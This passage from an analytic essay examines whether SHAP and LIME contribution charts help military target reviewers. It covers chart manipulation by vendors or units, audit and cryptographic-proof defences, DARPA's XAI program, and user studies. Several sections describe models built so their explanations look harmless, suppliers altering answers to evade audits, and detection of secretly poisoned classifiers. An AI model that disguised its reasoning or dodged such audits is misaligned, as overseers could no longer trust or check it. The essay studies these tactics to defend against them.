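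Manipulation is a more serious problem than selection. Experiments since 2020 have shown that a model's owner can make SHAP, LIME and gradient explanations look harmless while the model relies on something else. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys this work and the proposed defences.

### The vendor, the unit and the investigator

A vendor may control the chart's method and settings as well as the model. It gains from charts that look sensible in a demonstration. It also has commercial reasons to keep the model secret, which makes the charts hard for anyone else to check.

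A unit under pressure to nominate people may control only the comparison population, but that can be enough to make the chart more convincing. Reviewers who know that phones often change hands in wartime will question a long phone bar. As an earlier example showed, the unit can shorten the bar by comparing the man with wartime residents instead of prewar ones. An honest analyst might make the same change to keep the comparison up to date, and the reviewer could not tell which motive was behind it.

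An investigator who examines a strike afterwards gets all their information second-hand. By then the army may have retrained the classifier or corrected the man's file, and it benefits from a chart that makes the strike look well founded. Bordt and colleagues point out that people who expect to answer many more questions have a reason to be accurate, because a false explanation would make others trust them less later. That reason is much weaker in a single exchange, and an investigation may well be one. The investigator therefore needs the original chart and the settings and data that the army saved with it.

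### Fixing the choices in advance

The easiest defence is to settle the choices before anyone knows which cases they will affect. Hinns and colleagues recommend that suppliers declare their seeds in advance, state how many model runs they use, and follow a shared standard for their field. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) concludes that a feature ranking is credible only if others can audit the queries, comparison records and replacement values behind it. The paper acknowledges that it does not report seeds and explainer settings that an exact replication of its results would need, so such details can be left out without bad intent.

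For target review, the rules might look like this:

| Choice | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Method, output and settings | The army, in one standard for all units | Before anyone uses the system |
| Model version | The developer, who gives the examiner a sealed copy | Before each release |
| Comparison population | The examiner, by a written rule | Every month |
| Random seed | The examiner and the unit, who each supply a number | After the unit files the nomination |

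Under these rules, a unit cannot try several charts and submit the one it likes. But a developer who knows the standard could still choose, from several equally accurate models, the one whose charts look best under it. The examiner chooses the baseline, but may have to draw the baseline population from the army's records. An examiner appointed by the army may also prefer some findings to others.

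### Giving an examiner the model

Scores and charts alone are not enough for an audit, even if many people pool theirs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) covers methods such as LIME and gradients, which describe a model with a simple rule in a small region around each case. To check the rule, an auditor needs other real cases from the same region. Halving the share of the population in each region therefore roughly doubles the number of cases an audit needs.

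In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's artificial examples, a reasonably accurate rule covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. The limit may be less severe on real data, and the theorem does not cover SHAP, which does not define a region where its explanation applies. But SHAP charts are no easier to check from the outside, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion that auditors need more access to the model seems right for SHAP too.

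An examiner with access to the model can recompute the chart and detect wrong bars, undeclared settings or a chart that came from a different model. The examiner still can't tell whether the supplier chose the most convenient of several defensible settings or threw away other runs. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the supplied chart and test the model directly. This is good advice for yes-or-no records. The phone bar in the first table ranges from 0 to 50, while the rerun test gives 40 every time, as long as the examiner chooses the replacement value. With hundreds of features, bars may still help examiners decide what to test first, but they should compute the bars themselves.

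Recomputing every chart could take a lot of computation. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted party calculates attributions and a weaker one checks them. The checker's work does not grow with the size of the dataset, though halving the tolerated error takes about four times as much work. The paper's attributions divide credit among training records, but the mathematics covers any additive formula over yes-or-no inputs, which is the kind of formula LIME and KernelSHAP fit.

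The model in the field may also differ from the examiner's copy. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), which concerns fairness audits, gives the chance that planted test cases with known answers will reveal a supplier who alters some of its answers:

```
chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k
```

Here the supplier alters m of its n answers, the examiner plants k cases, and q is the chance that a planted case ends up in the audit. The examiner could work out the right answers beforehand on the sealed copy. If every planted case reaches the audit and the supplier alters 1 percent of its answers, the examiner will detect this 63 percent of the time with 100 planted cases and 95 percent of the time with 300. If the supplier alters only one answer in 10,000, the examiner will detect it 3 percent of the time with 300 cases. The planted cases also have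 to look real, or the supplier could treat them differently.

Bordt and colleagues warn that even full access to the code and training data leaves room for manipulation, and that a thorough examination takes many people. They argue that removing all of the supplier's discretion would require banning black-box models and using models that people can read directly, such as the formula for the example score. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this.

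### Statistical detection

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, built a detector for auditors who can run a model but not look inside it. The detector records the model's outputs for real people, then compares the model's outputs for each altered record that SHAP or LIME creates with those for the 15 most similar real people. It raises an alarm if the outputs for altered records look out of place much more often than those for real ones.

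They tested it on data about reoffending, credit and crime rates, with three honest and five manipulated models for each explanation method. A suitable cutoff separated the two groups perfectly:

| Explanation method | Scores of honest models | Scores of manipulated models |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

The result for SHAP is encouraging. For LIME, the gap is only 0.01, and some scores varied by about that much between repeated trials, so a cutoff fixed in advance could easily have failed. The decision rules were also very simple, and most used a single feature.

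The detector needs realistic records and many model runs, and Carmichael and Scheirer did not test it on a supplier who manipulates only some answers. It also cannot detect when a supplier picks a convenient but legitimate baseline. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), another work on fairness audits, argues that auditors need prior knowledge of what honest answers would probably look like. Such knowledge is hard to get in target review because the army holds most of the relevant records. An alarm would be a good reason to withdraw a chart, but the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the chart is honest.

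### Cryptographic proof

A supplier may refuse to show anyone the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data behind it. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, used this technique to prove that LIME bars came from a particular model. Their system works as follows:

1. Before any case arrives, the owner publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The owner can commit to the LIME settings too, or publish them.
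2. The person who wants an explanation sends a random number. The software combines it with one that the owner has already committed to, so neither side can choose which altered copies LIME uses.
3. The owner returns the score, the bars and a proof.
4. The recipient checks the proof against the commitment.

For standard LIME on small neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and about 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes. The networks had two layers of 16 units, and the data had 14 to 23 features. The study also covered forests of five or six decision trees, but a target classifier could have thousands of trees.

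The computation needed for a proof rises steeply for large models. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system taking 147.7 seconds to prove a language model's 64-token response, about 1,560 times as long as the model took to generate it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs of model outputs as still requiring research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them.

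A proof like ExpProof's exposes a supplier who scores people with one model and explains the scores with another, changes the settings after committing to them, or reports bars that LIME did not produce. The shared random number prevents the supplier from choosing a seed that gives a favorable explanation. But the proof does not show that the man's records are correct or that LIME describes the model well. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that it cannot detect a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations.

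They suggest that proofs of training could close this last gap. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops such proofs for language models. The proofs show that the committed weights reach a stated result on public test sequences. A model trained to look harmless might reach that result too, so a proof for target review would have to cover both how the developers trained the model and how well it performs.

The link between the proof and the model also needs checking. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for bank supervisors, reports that its current software does not let an examiner check a proof against model weights that the bank discloses separately. An army with the same gap could have a valid proof about a model other than the one in the field. SHAP charts would need their own proof system, since *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley scores only for training data, not for features.

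An army that owns its classifier has little need for such proofs, because it can give the model to an examiner with the right security clearance. The proofs would be more useful when a vendor refuses access, or when an allied government or outside investigator has to check a secret model.

### Developers who debug their own model

Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to adversarial situations. Developers looking for faults in their own model, like the hospital researchers who used SHAP bars to find a problem with an anaesthesia feature, have no reason to mislead themselves. The freedom to try several methods and baselines helps them, because each may reveal a different fault.

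An army as a whole may be in the same position, since it gains nothing from attacking the wrong man, but a unit that has to produce more names this week, or a vendor whose contract is up for renewal, has other interests as well. Developers' interests can also change. If a strike goes wrong, the people who used the charts to look for faults may have to defend the system, so the investigator should recompute the charts independently.

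## What DARPA's Explainable AI program built for analysts and found

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program from 2017 to 2021. One of its two problem areas concerned an intelligence analyst whose job is much like a target reviewer's. Software recommends items to the analyst, many of them false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which to pursue.

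DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two more difficulties. The analyst has to notice when a model has drifted, meaning it no longer fits current conditions, as when wartime makes frequent phone changes common. It also takes the analyst time to work out whether the evidence behind a recommendation supports or contradicts a hypothesis. DARPA expected explanations to help with all of this. Gunning (2016), the program's manager, said in a briefing for bidders, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that test users would have to separate the good recommendations from the false alarms.

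The other problem area concerned an operator who decides when to hand a mission to an autonomous system, such as a drone.

### Three strategies and twelve teams

DARPA proposed three ways to make a model easier to explain:

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or trains a second network to describe what the first one does.
- **Interpretable models** have a structure that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a diagram of causes.
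- **Model induction** runs experiments on an existing model and infers a simpler approximation of it. The call gives LIME as an example, and KernelSHAP works in a similar way.

Eleven teams developed systems. Five worked only on the analyst's problem, three only on the operator's and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. DARPA expected to spend between $800,000 and $2 million a year on each development team.

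### How the program judged an explanation

In 2019, two years into the program, Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, wrote that it would be convenient to measure explanations automatically, but that the real test is whether they help people. That takes experiments with users, which the usual faithfulness measures do not need. The evaluation plan had four conditions:

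1. People use the explainable system with its explanations turned off.
2. They use it with full explanations.
3. They use it with only part of each explanation.
4. They use a standard system that cannot explain itself.

The first and fourth conditions measure different things, because an explainable model can be more or less accurate than a standard one. Suppose analysts catch 60 percent of false alarms with the standard system, 68 percent with the explainable system when its explanations are off, and 70 percent when they are on. The explainable system adds 10 points, but its explanations account for only 2 of them. A vendor who compared only the second and fourth conditions could credit the explanations with all 10.

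The program also had five measures of whether an explanation works. The right-hand column applies them to the example score:

| Measure | What it covers | For the man who scores 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets set criteria, such as being complete and true | The bars add up correctly and match the rerun test |
| Explanation satisfaction | The user's own rating of the explanation | The reviewer calls the chart clear and useful |
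| Mental model | Whether the user understands the system and can predict what it will do | The reviewer expects a score of 40 without the phone changes |
| Task performance | How well the user does the job that the system supports | The reviewer finds the wrong entry in the handset register |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether the user knows when to rely on the system | The reviewer relies on the score less once most people change phones often |

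According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, DARPA's framework assumed that explanations improve the user's mental model and performance, which then produce appropriate trust. A contribution chart could fail to improve the mental model, because a reviewer who subtracts the phone bar from the score will expect 65 when the correct figure is 40. The review also cites a proposal that a good explanation should let users answer questions about what the system would do in other circumstances, which the chart fails to do for two of its three bars.

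DARPA's original framework included a sixth measure, correctability, meaning whether users could identify and correct the system's errors. DARPA counted it as "extra credit" because it thought correcting mistakes was beyond most machine learning of the time. Gunning and Aha still show it in a diagram but leave it out of their table of measures. It seems that correctability should be a main measure for target review, since finding bad records is most of the reviewer's job.

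### Mostly pictures, video and text

Eight of the eleven teams worked on the analyst's problem. Gunning and Aha list what they chose for their first tests:

| Team | Test problems for the analyst |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Answering questions about images; filtering images and video |
| Charles River Analytics | Detecting pedestrians; recognising activities in video |
| UCLA | Understanding scenes and events across a network of cameras |
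| SRI International | Answering questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Answering questions about images and video |
| UT Dallas | Recognising activities, such as cooking, from video and text |
| Texas A&M | Several tasks with data from Twitter, Facebook, news sites and image collections |
| Rutgers | Images, collections of text, questions about images, and events in films |

None of these is a score for a person that combines several intelligence sources. UCLA, which used multiple cameras, and UT Dallas, which used video and text, came closest to combining sources. Texas A&M came closest in subject matter because it worked with social media data. The call had asked for structured data, such as tables of records, as well as images and video. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update (Gunning, 2017), shows that Texas A&M planned to use data from UCI and Kaggle,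 two public collections with many such tables, but neither is in the 2019 list. By November 2017, the candidates for a common analyst problem were activity recognition and questions about images.

This limits how far the program's findings apply to an army's target scores. An analyst can check a video label such as "two trucks performing a loading activity", DARPA's own example, by watching the video, but a reviewer can't tell from a row of phone records whether a man belongs to an armed group. An explanation that helps someone check a video may therefore help a reviewer much less.

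Several teams displayed attributions, mostly as heat maps. Texas A&M combined heat maps with clusters of topics to show which features mattered. Raytheon BBN used Grad-CAM to mark the parts of an image that affected an answer, and SRI highlighted the evidence picked out by its networks' attention mechanisms. Oregon State University, which worked only on the operator's problem, also tested a bar chart.

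*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) compared two displays of this kind on a task close to an analyst's. An assistant judged news stories and showed some users how much each feature of a story contributed to its judgment, while others saw a heat map over the story's words. On average, users thought the assistant was right 58.7 percent of the time with the feature display and 45.6 percent of the time with the heat map. The heat map lowered trust when people realised that the assistant was relying on keywords, which is useful for a display to reveal. But the explanations did not significantly increase how often users agreed with the assistant, and the higher rating for the feature display is an improvement only if the assistant was accurate enough to justify it.

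### What 12,700 participants showed

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Matt Turek, summarises the program's user studies. The Pentagon's operational test office names Turek as project lead in *XAI* (DOT&E, 2022). About 12,700 people took part in the studies. Of these, 10,800 (85 percent) worked through an experiment without supervision, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900. Probably few of the unsupervised participants were trained analysts. The slides give general findings without effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much any of them would matter in practice.

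Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that didn't. This is the least useful finding for target review, because people can like a chart that misleads them. If an army asked its reviewers whether they wanted contribution charts, they would probably say yes, but the army would learn little about whether the charts improved their decisions.

Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. Target review is certainly hard, but this finding seems to support using a chart there only when the difficulty comes from a complicated model, because a chart can't make up for poor evidence.

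Explanations also helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. This is the most promising result, since a reviewer is there to catch errors, but the benefit probably depends on the kind of error, because the snow in the wolf heat maps was easy to spot, while a contact bar based on someone else's calls looks normal.

The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse. Results could also change over time, so a reviewer's tenth chart may affect them differently from their thousandth. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), which concerns video activity recognition, cites a related finding that the order in which people saw a system's right and wrong answers affected their understanding and performance more than the explanations did. A reviewer whose first few dozen nominations all turn out to be sound may start to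 trust the score whatever the charts show.

In one of the medical studies, by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, the software explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar examples from its training data. Turek reports that radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. The explanations may well have taught them how the software behaved. But a target reviewer has to judge whether the classifier is right about the person, as well as know what it will do.

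### Bars and heat maps in a strategy game

Of these studies, Oregon State's came closest to testing contribution charts. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a simple war game in which an AI controlled a tank and had to attack one of four targets each turn. For each target, the AI predicted six kinds of future gain or loss, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one. It added the six numbers and attacked the target with the highest total.

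A bar chart showed the six numbers for each target. Unlike SHAP bars, these were the actual numbers the AI added to get its total, so no one had to choose a baseline or divide joint effects between bars. The study therefore tested bars under better conditions than a target reviewer is likely to have.

The heat maps worked more like a rerun test. The software changed one property of an object, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and recorded how much the AI's predictions changed. Brighter colours meant a larger change.

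The 124 participants had never studied AI, though most had played similar games. The researchers divided them into four groups, which saw the bars, the heat maps, both or neither. Over 14 turns, each person predicted the AI's next target, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the AI made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

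People who saw both displays described the AI significantly better than people who saw neither. Taken separately, the bars made a significant difference, and the heat maps made a smaller one that fell just short of statistical significance. People also learned different things from the two displays. Of those who noticed that the AI changed its behaviour when it was about to die, about two thirds had seen the heat maps. Only eight people noticed that the AI expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked an enemy. All eight had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed this fault.

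Predictions were much less consistent:

| Situation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Four easy turns | At least 75 percent of people without explanations predicted correctly |
| Three other turns | People with both displays did worst, and people with neither did best |
| Two turns where the AI attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of similar enemies | Every group did no better than random guessing |
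| One of those two turns | Everyone who had only the bars was wrong |

Nobody got better at predicting as the game went on. Each display slowed people down, and having both slowed them by more than the two delays added together. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though they had at least eight minutes per turn. Some of Lavender's reviewers reportedly had 20 seconds. This is a reason to be cautious about adding more to a target review screen, including the rerun scores that would correct a misleading bar. A reviewer can answer a more direct question with rerun scores than with a heat map, but an army would still need to test whether reviewers can use the scores quickly.

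*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how the team next adapted the US Army's after-action review, a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. The team suspected that people were struggling partly because they had to invent their own way of using the explanations. In the adapted review, people predict the AI's next move before they see it, then explain what happened and write down what they have learned.

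The team tested this on a more complex game with ten known flaws in the AI's reasoning. Both groups had the same explanations, but only one followed the review procedure. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 in the other. Some of the 13.2 must have been repeats or mistakes, since there were only ten flaws, but the group found a significantly larger share of the real flaws, and a larger share of its reports were correct.

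This is the program's most useful result for anyone designing a review process. Asking reviewers to write down which records they think the score depends on before they see the chart would take little effort and make it easier for them to notice when the classifier behaves differently from what they expected. The benefit might not carry over, though, because the study's participants were looking for repeated flaws in one system, while a reviewer has to find an error in one man's file.

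### When there is nothing sensible to explain

Charles River Analytics began with an AI that played Amidar, an old Atari game, about as well as a person. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, 2021) wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy", which implies that the AI would have kept going without the enemy there. But when they changed the game slightly, the AI's responses followed no consistent pattern.

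The researchers spent a long time debugging the explanation software before they suspected the AI. When they removed enemies, moved the player or marked part of the board as visited, the AI's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had not learned a general rule that the software could explain.

A target classifier could have the same fault, and a contribution chart might hide it. SHAP produces bars that add up for any model, including one that has memorised its training records. An earlier experiment on breast cancer data showed that charts from a classifier trained on random labels can look much like charts from a good one. Testing the classifier on new people and on slightly altered records is therefore more urgent than improving its charts.

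The team's next attempt, in the strategy game StarCraft II, also went badly at first. The AI needed for the task was too complicated for people without an AI background to understand in the hour or so they would have with the explanations. In a simpler version, players could choose whether to let an AI control some of their soldiers. They understood the AI better and played better with it after seeing explanations. The explanations came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement, although the team found no evidence of significant improvement without them.

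Participants also started with badly wrong ideas about how the AI worked, probably from the 50 to 100 hours they had already spent playing against commercial game software. Druce and colleagues found these ideas hard to correct. An experienced analyst might similarly assume that a new target score works like an older one.

Another difficulty was choosing which explanation to show, because many changes could have altered the AI's decision. Druce and colleagues compare this to asking why some flowers died. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had, but people normally mention only the gardener. Software has no general way to make that choice. A target reviewer has the same difficulty when removing either of two records would bring a man's score below the threshold.

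*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes the Palo Alto Research Center's study, in which AI-controlled drones delivered supplies to troops in simulated mountains and users had to decide which of two drones was better for each mission. The explanations covered what each drone did, why its abilities mattered and where on the map the risks were. The result was less encouraging, because explanations given after the decision had only a small effect on people's ability to pick the better drone themselves.

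Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful before a decision, which is when a reviewer sees a contribution chart. But they reached this conclusion by reflecting on their study, not by testing explanations shown earlier. Showing an explanation earlier also gives it more chance to persuade someone of a wrong answer, a risk that later experiments on reviewers have examined.

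### From analysts to software testers

Some of the program's clearest successes involved finding or fixing faults in models. Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University for detecting poisoned classifiers, which someone has secretly trained to give wrong answers when a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detection systems alone. The work was done with TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. At Berkeley, a technique called guided zoom checked whether an image classifier was using the same kind of evidence as in its training. It raised accuracy in identifying aircraft types from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, with no reviewer involved.

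Kitware, a company on the program's Berkeley team, received a one-year follow-on project to build the first version of the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). *Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, describes the toolkit's main package, which is free and produces heat maps for image classifiers, object detectors and similar models. According to the XAITK documentation, the package is meant for data scientists and developers.

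Kitware (2024) then announced a $2.2 million Pentagon contract to continue the toolkit under the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which builds shared software for testing AI models across the Defense Department. A tester could use the toolkit's heat maps to check whether a vehicle detector responds to the vehicle or to the road beneath it. The toolkit would not help an analyst work out how much intercepts, location data and a handset register each contributed to a person's score.

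Turek's slides also cover how to evaluate a decision when there is no agreed right answer, a problem XAI had largely avoided. The proposal is to give the same difficult scenarios to a group of trusted people and to an AI, then measure how closely the AI's choices match the range of theirs. This could suit target review, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy, so an AI that makes the same mistakes as the trusted people will score well.

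## Measuring whether reviewers decide better with the chart

A chart can pass every software test and still fail to improve a reviewer's decisions, or even make them worse. To measure the chart's effect, researchers have to give people cases with and without it and count how often they decide correctly. The closest parallels to target review come from fraud detection, where analysts also read a model's score, look at the records behind it and decide what to do.

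### Eight versions of the chart, one screen

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested their eight versions of the Shapley value on people as well as on models. Thirty-seven participants made 3,735 case reviews. Five were professional fraud analysts, and about half of all participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. Only one of the five datasets contained real card payments. The others covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit.

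The screen layout stayed the same throughout and showed the model's score, how that score ranked among others, a chart of the four longest bars, and short reasons that software wrote from the bars, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the raw data. They marked each case as risk or no risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Some cases had no explanation, as a control.

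The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for correct decisions, confidence and time are relative to the control, and those for clarity are relative to the average version.

| What the bars compare the case with | Correct decisions | Confidence | Clarity | Typical review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | +16% |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | +3% |
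| Random values within the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | +11% |
| Real records (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | +1% |
| Real values, each drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | +6% |
| Records that resemble the case (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | +5% |
| Altered copies with a different result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0% |
| Records with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | +4% |

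Suppose people decide correctly 80 percent of the time without a chart, or odds of 4 to 1. A ratio of 1.19 would raise that to almost 83 percent, and a ratio of 0.76 would lower it to 75 percent. None of the accuracy ratios differs reliably from 1, but the margins of error are wide, running from about 74 to 86 percent for the all-zero baseline. The study is good evidence against a large improvement, but it can't rule out a gain or loss of several points.

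Participants were more confident with all eight versions than in the control, most clearly with average values, conditional bars and altered copies. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated answer. That goes a little beyond their data, because extra confidence does harm only if it changes what people do, for example by making them check fewer records. But confidence was clearly a poor warning of mistakes. With each step up in the model's error, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81 percent, while the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only 20 percent.

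The usual quality metrics did not predict which charts people would find clear or which would make them confident. The all-zero version did best on the deletion test and the version with a chosen score range did best on the insertion test, but people found both confusing. People were less confident when a chart concentrated the points in a few features, although developers often assume such charts are easier to read. The researchers did not check the metrics against accuracy in the same way, and accuracy differed little between versions, so there was little to predict.

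A chart that compares a man with people just under the threshold uses a chosen score range, a format that received a poor clarity rating. The chart still gives useful information, but an army should test whether reviewers understand it before adding it to the screen.

### Real charts and fake ones

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a study with fewer people but a more realistic task. Three professional analysts reviewed online purchases that a merchant's model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. They could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. About 15 percent of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real work, and each condition had 500 purchases.

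Two conditions used fake charts. One showed features that the software picked at random, and the other showed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP chart | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% |
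| Data, score and LIME chart | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding the real charts brought no further measurable improvement, and the TreeSHAP chart slowed them by 16 seconds per purchase. Analysts said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 percent with the LIME chart. They rated the fake charts much lower than the real ones, so they could tell them apart, but their decisions were about as good with either.

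Accuracy is misleading at this fraud rate because an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85 percent of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. The share of frauds caught fell from 49 to 38 percent, but that is a difference of only about 8 frauds out of 75, which could easily be chance. The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with the charts last, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

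In an earlier study of the same task, Jesus and colleagues had concluded that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the purchases in that study were fraudulent, and the analysts could not escalate cases. The later study used the same analysts under realistic conditions and found no such benefit. A trial of target review could mislead an army in the same way if half the nominations in it were wrong.

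### The gain over showing the score alone

A chart normally comes with a score, so a fair test has to separate the chart's effect from the score's. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues did this in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, with 300 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants judged either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation.

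The explanation was a rule naming a few features that were enough to settle the prediction, whatever the other features were. An example is the sentence suggested earlier for the reviewer's screen, that contact and phone changes together keep the score at 80 or more. On the income task, both groups with AI help did better than the group without it, but explanations made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, the three groups did about equally well. Four of the 100 people with explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 10 of the 100 who saw only its predictions.

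Explanations raised confidence in the fraud studies but not in this experiment. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers would have wrongly concluded from the income task that explanations help.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. The meta-analysis measures gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how much accuracy varies between people. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, one standard deviation was about 11 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of the size of the gains:

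| AI with explanations, compared with | Participants | Average gain | 95% interval | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 6 points |
| AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1 point |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answer. Even the one point may be too high. The gain over AI alone was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Common problems included unclear random assignment, participants dropped from the analysis and no analysis plan on record. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the gain fell to 0.07, and the interval included zero.

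The average gain was 0.11 for bars and other displays of feature importance, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The first of these is reliably above zero, but the differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant, so these figures are a weak reason to prefer a bar chart.

The analysis covers only experiments in which each person worked under one condition. The fraud studies used another design, so they are separate evidence for the same conclusion. Results also varied considerably between tasks, and an average gain can be near zero when some displays help and others do harm.

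### How explanations can mislead people

Showing people which features mattered can make them follow an AI more often whether or not it is right. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found this pattern on two prediction tasks and suggests it as the reason such explanations may fail to improve accuracy, since people decide better when the AI is right but worse when it is wrong. In target review, this would be a bad result even if the gains and losses cancelled out, because a reviewer is there mainly to catch wrong nominations.

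Written explanations carry a similar risk. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a news report, describes research from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The research suggests that people may decide worse when an AI gives its reasons than when it only makes a recommendation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations that language models write from the output of methods such as SHAP. It concludes that people use these texts as a reason to trust the system but get little help from them with the decision itself. An army that replaced the chart's bars with a fluent paragraph might therefore make the problem worse.

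A chart can also change how much weight people give to each piece of evidence. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations shifted these weights and sometimes led to worse decisions. A reviewer who sees a long contact bar may spend his few minutes on the intercepts and never open the handset register.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, in *Don't Be Fooled*, call the damage done by incorrect explanations a misinformation effect. A correct chart can also mislead, as when a reviewer subtracts the phone bar from the score. Asking reviewers whether the chart is clear would not reveal this mistake.

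### People who don't look

Reviewers may also ignore an explanation that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided who should receive real loans of $10,000. An AI rated one applicant low risk and the other high risk. *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the research from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation.

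Some participants earned a bonus if the borrower repaid. They were more eager than others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially after learning that the explanations might involve race or gender. When the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference almost disappeared. These participants seem to have avoided information that might make a profitable choice uncomfortable. A reviewer under pressure to approve more names could have a similar reason not to open a chart.

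A second experiment had no moral conflict. The AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason, and then found out that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. The explanation was now more valuable, because participants could discount the rating if it was based on the gap, but they offered 25.6 percent less for it. Their offers rose only after the researchers explained this logic to them.

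Similarly, knowing that a man lost his phone when his house was bombed helps a reviewer most when a chart or rerun test also shows how much the score depends on phone changes. The experiment suggests that many reviewers would not connect the two without training.

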